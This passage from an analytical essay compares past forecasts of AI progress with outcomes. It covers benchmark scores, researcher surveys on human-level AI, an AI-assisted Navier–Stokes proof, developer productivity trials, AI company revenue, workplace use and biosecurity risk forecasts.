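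| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within 24 minutes of the other two medians. Todd, who had forecast 6 hours, judged in October that he was on track.

The panelists' forecasts for the end of 2026 were defensible at the time. Time horizons at the 50% success rate had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019. At that pace, 1.5 hours in April would have grown to a little under 4 hours by the end of December, so the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only slightly below the old trend.

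Their forecasts for 8 hours are harder to reconcile with it. The experts expected the time horizon to grow by a factor of about 2.3 in the eight months to the end of 2026. Reaching 8 hours from there requires growth by almost the same factor again, but they didn't expect that until 2030. The superforecasters expected it in 2028, so they were the more optimistic group here, unlike in the XPT and on most LEAP questions. Nobody can score these dates yet, and a median date can be late for sensible reasons, such as a real chance that progress stalls. Still, both groups expected growth to slow sharply soon after 2026.

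Todd gives a similar account of his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier pace, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between, but the faster pace continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a low score tends to grow by multiplication, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, but his forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro dates from the last weeks of that year.

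### Why the two surveys came out differently

AI Digest's respondents did better than LEAP's panelists despite having less information. On FrontierMath, which both groups forecast, the AI Digest respondents, answering by January 2025, expected a score of 40% at the end of that year, while most LEAP panelists, answering months later, expected less than 32% at the end of 2026. LEAP's more distant dates don't fully explain the difference. Its LiveCodeBench Pro question for 2026 had about the same time horizon as the AI Digest questions, and the experts' median proved too low within weeks.

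The choice of benchmarks explains some of the difference. A forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified can't be more than 12 points too low, whereas the record on LiveCodeBench Pro started near 7% and could rise many times over. The arrival of o3 also led the AI Digest respondents to raise their FrontierMath forecasts, which would otherwise have been about 30 points too low. The survey's organisers recruited largely through their own newsletter and social media, where many people expect human-level AI soon. This may explain more of the difference than anything the respondents had learned from earlier errors.

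The error of 2022 therefore persisted in one group of forecasters but had mostly gone in another, so it is risky to correct both in the same way. If a planner had added 20 points to every median to allow for surprises like those on MATH and MMLU, the experts' LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026 would have risen to 34%, almost exactly GPT-5.2's score. The AI Digest forecasts would have become slightly worse on average, with the forecast for SWE-bench Verified above 100% and the one for FrontierMath 19 points too high.

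## How have AI researchers' dates for tasks and for human-level AI held up?

Benchmark forecasts mostly look one to five years ahead, but AI researchers have also predicted dates decades away since the 1950s, and the oldest of those dates passed long ago. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. The theorem prediction didn't come true until at least 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do, which they still aren't.

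*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like amateurs'. If people in every decade expect human-level AI in about twenty years, their dates reflect habit more than evidence.

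However, the 95 predictions came from people who had chosen to publish one, and AI Impacts later found that such people give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed early forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people now commonly exaggerate how strong it was. Nearly two-thirds of the dates also fell outside the 15-to-25-year window, so they clustered only loosely.

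Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the only forecasts of it that have been proven wrong so far are ones that were too early. If it arrives in 2035, forecasts of later years will turn out to have been too late. The failed forecasts show that some experts were badly over-optimistic, but they don't show that experts in general were.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for their dates instead of collecting published ones. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is an easier standard than ESPAI's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

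### Four rounds of the same survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ESPAI date for HLMI is calculated. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and average the curves. The ESPAI date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so although it is usually called a median, it isn't the middle answer.

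| Round | HLMI, 50% chance | HLMI, 10% chance | All occupations automatable, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2025 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2029 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2027 | 2116 |

The last column comes from a question about occupations instead of tasks, and the large gap between the answers to the two questions is mostly a puzzling effect of wording. The date also depends on how the answers are analysed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions, which would give a date later than 2047.

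AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's full title ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers' expected dates moved earlier again.

Only one of the HLMI forecasts in the table has reached its date. In 2016, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive. The error is −0.1, which a well-calibrated forecaster would get on nine out of ten forecasts of 10%.

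### What the 13-year revision shows

The later dates haven't arrived yet, so people often judge them by how forecasters have revised them. Forecasters who expect their next date to be earlier should already have moved their current one. A long run of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that they were too slow to take account of what they knew.

ESPAI's dates have been revised only a few times. The HLMI date moved one year closer between 2016 and 2022, and then 13 years closer in the fourteen months to October 2023. Even if 2024 counts as a third move closer, all three would go that way by chance one time in eight if moves in either direction were equally likely. Other dates in the survey moved both ways. Between 2016 and 2022, the 10% date for HLMI moved four years later and the date for occupations moved 26 years later. If Müller and Bostrom's poll is included in the series,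 the expected date for advanced AI went from the 2040s to about 2060 and then back to the 2040s. The poll's easier definition may explain some of that change.

An unbiased forecaster can also expect to move a 50% date closer. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough and HLMI arrives in 2035, and a 60% chance that they aren't and it arrives in 2075. The 50% date is then 2075. If next year's results will show which is true, that date has a 60% chance of staying at 2075 and a 40% chance of moving to 2035, so on average it moves 16 years earlier. The researcher's mean date is 2059, and its average change is zero. The rule against predictable revisions applies to means and to the probability of an event by a fixed year, but not to medians, which are what most surveys publish.

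ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first Claude models all came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and good forecasters should revise their forecasts substantially after news that big. A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the revision. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

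The jump in the HLMI date looks stranger beside the dates for particular tasks. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved by only one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but respondents still seem to have changed their minds about AI in general much more than about what it would do next. The revised HLMI date may also be no more accurate than the old one, because forecasters can overcorrect. After o3, AI Digest's respondents raised their FrontierMath forecasts too far.

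### Tasks that can be checked

ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do specific tasks. The 2023 round included 39 tasks and gave each respondent four, so each task drew about 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if no laboratory wants to.

Nobody referees these forecasts. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 in the later rounds, regardless of whether its own researchers thought AI could already do it. The outcomes below therefore rest on developers' published tests, outside reviewers or the plain absence of a success. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

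| Task | Round | 50% date | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals in its developers' 2019 tests | +1 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Not met by 2022 | Negative |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2016 | 2022 | Not met by 2022 | Negative |
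| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2016 | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade on a US history exam in OpenAI's 2023 tests | +3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 in 2025 | +25 |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not met, not yet due | None yet |
| Research and write a good machine learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Disputed; a paper by Sakana AI's system passed workshop review in 2025 | +17 if it counts |
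| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI's model solved one in 2026 | +24 |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. Pluribus played separate hands against five opponents rather than a tournament. The essay has to pass plagiarism detectors, and people disagree about whether that includes AI-writing detectors. DeepSeek's model worked on the problems from the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human scored 90, but not under contest conditions. Sakana's paper passed review at a workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference the survey question is about.

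The two forecasts that failed are the hardest to judge. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players, but it wasn't reliably better than the very best, and DeepMind then moved on to other work. A defender of the forecast can argue that DeepMind could have reached that level within a year if it had chosen to, and the survey's definition allows that argument. It is easier to show that a forecast underestimated progress than that it overestimated it, because one successful demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but repeated failure doesn't quite prove that it isn't.

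The sizes of the errors are also hard to compare, because by the end of 2026 a forecast of 2050 can already be 24 years too late, while a forecast of 2022 can be only four years too early. If robots first match shop staff at folding laundry in 2035, the error in the 2022 forecast for that task will grow to −13. The table therefore has errors in both directions, but we can't yet conclude from it that the positive ones, where the forecast was too late, are larger on average. The large positive errors are on mathematics, where they no longer depend much on judgment.

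### The last task on the list

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. In 2023 AI Impacts added a question to ESPAI about when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as these, will be able to solve one "without more input from humans". Respondents gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by 2050, later than for any of the other 38 tasks. That was also three years later than their date for HLMI, even though HLMI would outperform all humans, including mathematicians.

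The events of 2023 did not change researchers' expectations about mathematics either. A related question asks when AI will routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish, choosing the theorems itself. Respondents put this 22 years away, in 2045. Among those who answered by naming years, that date had moved by less than a tenth of a year since 2022, while the date for HLMI had moved more than 12 years closer.

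The December 2024 round, held less than two years before the event, put the open problem at about 2054, according to Todd. That is four years later than the earlier forecast of 2050. Some of the change may come from the method, because Todd describes 2054 as the median estimate and the 2050 date comes from the averaged curve, but researchers had not brought the date forward in either case.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether solutions to the equations for fluid motion always stay smooth or can break down, with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. The model proved that they can break down. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the breakdown happens in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, and OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. The work took 10,000 AI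 agents 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

The errors are +24 years for the 2023 round and +28 for the 2024 round. If anything, they are slightly too small, because a task is feasible in the survey's sense once a laboratory could do it within a year. If OpenAI could do the task by September 2026, it may have been feasible as early as September 2025.

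### Did the system work alone?

The most likely objection to that score concerns the condition about human input. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between groups of agents that were pursuing different lines of reasoning.

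The origin of the approach is also disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies the allegations. Apart from that dispute, the model had a good deal of human work to build on. Quanta Magazine traces the idea that fluid equations might break down through a 2013 result on simpler equations for fluid in a spinning cylinder and a 2019 paper that made mathematicians suspect that the Navier–Stokes equations might break down too.

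The AI's use of earlier mathematics shouldn't weaken the case that the forecast was too late, since human mathematicians rely on earlier work too. The researchers' part in the search is a better reason for doubt, and on a strict reading AI still hadn't done the task in September. But the researchers' job was to pass promising ideas between groups of agents, and it looks like software could do this within a year, which would make the task feasible. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A date in the 2050s would be right only if it took more than twenty years to remove the last human help.

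### Who came closer

On a similar question with different conditions, the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Those who gave high figures often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

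An error of +0.4 on a 60% forecast is unremarkable, and the question could only have closed this early if the answer was yes. The forecast is more useful as a comparison with AI researchers' answers. At least half of the experts thought a solution by 2040 was more likely than not, while a few months earlier AI researchers had given a date about 14 years later. Part of the difference may arise because the ESPAI date combines answers to a question asked in two ways, one of which produces later dates.

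One of several Metaculus questions on the subject, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), drew only 17 forecasters. Their median was December 2035, and they gave about a one in four chance of a solution before 2030. The question resolves only if the system operates independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publishes the proof, so it will resolve some time after the proof, if the result qualifies at all. If it had resolved on the day of the announcement, the median would have been about 9 years too late, a third of the ESPAI error.

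*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (user isinlor, 2020) is about who solves the problem, not when. In or after November 2025, its 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%, an error of +0.62. A forecaster could have been right about the pace of AI and still given a low probability because they expected a human to solve a problem first.

Forecasts with short deadlines give the clearest test, because they can soon be checked whether or not the event happens. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came. Todd gave a 7% chance of one by December 2027, which was badly off because a solution did come by then (an error of +0.93). In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary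 Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. That was a reasonable view before companies began training language models intensively by trial and error. The New York Times dates that shift to about two years before the proof, and says the method works well in mathematics because a system can check its answers. Respondents in October 2023 answered before the shift, and those in December 2024 had seen only its first results. They probably misjudged the Putnam contest, the Mathematical Olympiad and the open problem because they didn't foresee this change, so the three errors are closer to one large surprise than to three independent ones.

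The researchers were also wrong about the order in which machines would become able to do tasks. They expected robots to wire a new house in 2040, ten years before AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. AI solved the problem first, and electricians still wire houses. Moving every date 24 years earlier would correct the mathematics forecast, but it would move the wiring forecast to 2016, which is too early.

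## Do forecasters overestimate AI's effects on work, business and public life?

An AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics but hasn't taken over most people's jobs, and many people conclude that forecasters underestimate AI's performance on tests and overestimate its effects in ordinary use. This is plausible because benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear scoring, while most jobs involve vague goals, other people and old systems that don't fit together. If it is right, forecasts of AI's practical effects should mostly be too high, even though many benchmark forecasts were too low.

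### A trial with software developers

The strongest evidence for this view is a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

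Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and each took about two hours. Earlier trials had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, but AI can raise those counts even when developers get no more done. In this trial, the developers settled the list of tasks before the draw, so the time they took was a fairer measure.

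Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They received a detailed description of the study and could earn $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

| Group | Forecast change in time | Measured change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | −24% | +19% | −43 points |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | +19% | −57 points |
| Economists | −39% | +19% | −58 points |

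Working time should fall as AI improves, so the error here is the forecast minus the outcome. All three groups expected AI to save time, but it made the work take longer. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 2% to 39%. Even at the lower end, the developers' forecast would have been 26 points too optimistic. Using AI in the trial did little to correct the developers, who still thought afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

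The developers' forecasts of how much AI would help put the tasks in roughly the right order, but nearly all the forecasts were too high. AI didn't slow the developers down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them more on tasks where they expected less help.

The experts may have relied on earlier experiments. Peng and colleagues found a 56% speed-up on a programming task, and Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speed-up. The experts' average forecasts are about midway between the two. But Peng's volunteers wrote a basic web server from scratch, a standard exercise that appears many times in AI models' training data. METR's developers were working on old, complicated code they knew very well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar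 code.

The trial is weaker evidence about forecasting than its 104 forecasters suggest, because they all predicted a single result, the average for the same 16 developers. They were also judging existing tools rather than how fast AI would improve, and a forecaster who overrates this year's tools can still underrate next year's.

### The second trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

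METR thinks the real speed-up was larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

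Compared with the returning developers' new result, the economists' early-2025 forecast was too optimistic by 21 points instead of 58, and the developers' by only six. The true gaps may be even smaller because of what the trial missed. So the forecasters may have been roughly right about the size of the effect but expected it about a year too soon, although the data are too poor to confirm this.

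Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but the answers are hard to trust. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an interactive display of their data.

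Respondents also estimated how much AI multiplied the value of their work at other dates. The medians were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown among different people during a period that included March 2025. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

METR will soon be able to check the forecast for March 2027, but only by asking people again. If respondents exaggerate as much then as they do now, the forecast will look accurate even though both it and the new answers are too high.

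### Revenue

Forecasters have instead underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their current rate.

Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Some respondents may have forecast total sales for 2025, which would be lower than the annualised figure at the end of the year. But only two of the 33 written explanations clearly made that mistake, while nine clearly referred to annualised revenue.

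The respondents were not sceptics, either. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and they still missed nearly half of the revenue.

The next year's forecasts were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

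As with other questions that can close early, these results favour positive errors, where the forecast was too low, because nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until December. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and he thinks it may prove too optimistic. The forecasts for the two years depend heavily on the same two companies, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

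Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, not how much more productive it makes them. The developers in METR's study would presumably have paid for a tool that they believed was saving them a fifth of their time, although it was slowing them down. Forecasters could therefore underestimate AI's sales while overestimating its benefits. This explanation becomes less convincing the longer sales keep growing, since companies have reason to check whether an expensive tool is worth the money.

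### Use at work

Usage is another measure of AI's practical effects. In 2025 the LEAP panel forecast the share of US work hours in which workers use generative AI. The median expert expected 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to results quoted on Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. Todd puts the share at the end of 2025 at 5.7%, which is 1.7 points above the median forecast.

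This apparent under-forecasting comes from a figure in the question. The panelists read that the share had been 2% in September 2024. Murphy and colleagues explain that this number came from an early version of a study, and that the revised version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. So the share had already passed the experts' forecast for 2025 before they made it.

The experts expected AI use to double from the figure they saw, but it grew by about 40% in the revised data. If they had seen the revised figure of 4.1% and still expected use to double, they would have forecast 8.2%, an error of −2.5 points. If they had added two points to the revised figure, the error would have been only −0.4 points. The question's background text also included a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, so some experts may have started from more than 2%. Either way, they underestimated how much people used AI but probably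 overestimated how fast its use was growing.

The later forecasts look reasonable so far. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each quarter, it will be about 8% at the end of 2027, as the experts expected, and about 12% at the end of 2030. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each quarter, it will be about 19% in 2030. The experts' forecast of 18% is close to the second projection, while the public's median forecast of 10% is below both.

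These figures also come from workers' own reports, but they may be more reliable than estimates of productivity, because it is easier to remember whether you used a chatbot than to guess how long a task would have taken without one. In the same survey, workers reported that AI saved 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in late 2024.

### Public concern

AI Digest's respondents expected more public worry about AI than there was. They forecast the percentage of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.4% when they answered, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%. It rose only to 0.625%, so the forecast was about 1.4 points too high.

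A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would draw attention to AI. Epoch AI's analyst suspects that most people simply chose a small round number, but even 1% would have been too high.

A person who is very worried about AI but even more worried about prices would answer this question with prices, so the result is weak evidence of how many Americans were concerned about AI at all. But it suggests that people who follow AI closely overestimated how much others would care about it compared with other issues.

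### Self-driving vehicles, employment and growth

The surveys have no results yet on several of the most debated effects. The well-known failed predictions about radiologists came from individuals, and none of the four main surveys has a resolved forecast on radiology. The forecast for AI truck driving in the first ESPAI survey was 2027, which is still in the future.

LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving vehicles would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. For 2030, the median expert forecast 20%, the median member of the public 12% and the median superforecaster 8%. The experts' figure requires the share to double slightly more than once a year for six years. One expert pointed out that Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, was already growing faster than that, while those with low forecasts cited earlier failed promises about self-driving cars. The forecasts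 can first be checked in 2027, for which the experts' combined forecasts have a median of about 7%. The share would have to nearly triple every year to reach that level, so if these experts overestimate AI's practical effects, the 2027 result may be the first evidence of it.

The median LEAP expert expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The first check on this forecast is in January 2028. Growth below the forecast wouldn't necessarily mean that AI had a larger effect than expected, because the panelists forecast white-collar employment as a whole, not AI's effect on it.

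The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected people with at most a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2026, roughly the same as before. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predicted that US chatbot users in 2026 would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month. The measured amount will depend partly on how researchers word the question.

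*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), also published as National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046, contains the most detailed forecasts of AI's effect on the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper.

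Participants forecast US economic growth, the share of adults in the labour force and other quantities for 2030 and 2050. They then repeated these forecasts for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks.

The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-term forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

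None of these forecasts can be checked before 2030. Even then, if growth stayed at 2.0%, a forecast of 2.5% would be only half a point too high, and a mild recession could cause a miss that large. The forecasts for particular scenarios are even harder to score, because at most one of the three scenarios will happen.

Their advantage is that they separate AI's capabilities from its effects on the economy. Most of the economists' disagreement was about the effects, so they would still disagree about growth even if they agreed on how capable AI would become. The common view is that forecasters go wrong when they infer the effects from the capabilities. If AI progress turns out to be rapid and growth stays near 2%, the survey will show that they did.

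Large effects on growth and employment haven't appeared yet, but Todd notes that most forecasters didn't expect them by now. So the lack of these effects doesn't suggest that forecasters overestimated them.

### Errors by type of quantity

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' working time with AI, early 2025 | 24% to 39% less | 19% more | −43 to −58 points |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
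| Revenue of two AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | +$10 billion by July |
| Work hours using AI, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | +1.7 points |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |
| Self-driving trips, employment and growth | Various | Not yet due | None yet |

The common view that forecasters overestimate AI's effects holds for the developer trial and public concern, but each is a single result. Forecasters underestimated revenue in both years. For AI use at work, their forecasts were too high if we compare the percentages and probably too low if we compare the growth.

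Forecasts of AI's "real use" can err in different directions because the term covers both sales and productivity. A company can buy AI within days, and its payment counts as revenue whether or not the tool helps. Saving time takes longer, because workers have to learn which tasks to hand over and how to check the results. Forecasters who expect sales and time savings to arrive at the same pace will tend to underestimate sales and overestimate productivity, which is the pattern in these few cases.

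## Have forecasts of AI risk been too low or too high?

Survey organisers use the word "risk" for different things. It can mean a dangerous capability, such as matching expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, harm that people suffer, such as money lost to cybercrime, or a catastrophe that kills much or all of humanity. An AI system can have a dangerous capability for years before anyone uses it to hurt people, so forecasters could underestimate capabilities and overestimate harm at the same time. So far, outcomes are known only for some capabilities and for one large experiment on their practical effects.

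### Virology questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach several thresholds. One threshold was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments.

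Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the threshold by April 2025, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. AI had probably also reached a threshold on long written answers about biological threats.

Participants considered thirteen capability scenarios, and forecasts that put a capability too late are always the first to be proven wrong. Even allowing for this, the virology forecast was badly wrong, because o3 passed the threshold within months of the survey.

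The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The experts' median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if tests in early 2026 showed AI matching the top virology team. For a single forecaster, the 0.3% would have to be an average of the risks with and without that capability, weighted by how likely each case seemed. Even if the risk without it were zero, the chance of having the capability by then could be at most 20% (0.3 divided by 1.5). Group medians don't have to fit this limit exactly, but the low estimate of epidemic risk clearly depended on expecting the capability to arrive late.

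By the experts' own figures, o3's result should have raised the forecast to about 1.5%. But when the institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters some months later, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have differed. Or people may say that a test result would raise their forecasts, but not raise them when the result arrives.

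Some forecasters may also have been counting on safeguards. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest's respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models by the end of 2025. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework had four levels, from low to critical, in each of four areas. Epoch AI gives the median forecasts and the outcomes.

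| Area | Change | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | +0.70 |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | +0.40 |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | +0.35 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

If the forecasts were right and the three events independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time. The events probably weren't independent, so this is only mild evidence that the forecasts were too low. The outcome is a little more surprising because three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, yet they still thought a higher biological rating unlikely.

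OpenAI wrote the definitions and decided whether its models met them. A company can raise a rating out of caution before it has firm evidence, or delay raising one to avoid scrutiny, as some respondents expected OpenAI to do. So the forecasts were partly about OpenAI's decisions. In an extreme example, OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, partway through the forecast period.

A model could reach the high biological level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with basic training much better help in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that new kinds of threat would be hard for AI, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. But he thinks they underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second standard. Written tests can't establish how much non-experts benefit in practice, because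 much laboratory work depends on manual skill.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Nobody gave participants protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in laboratories.

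The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median forecasts with the actual results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
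| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

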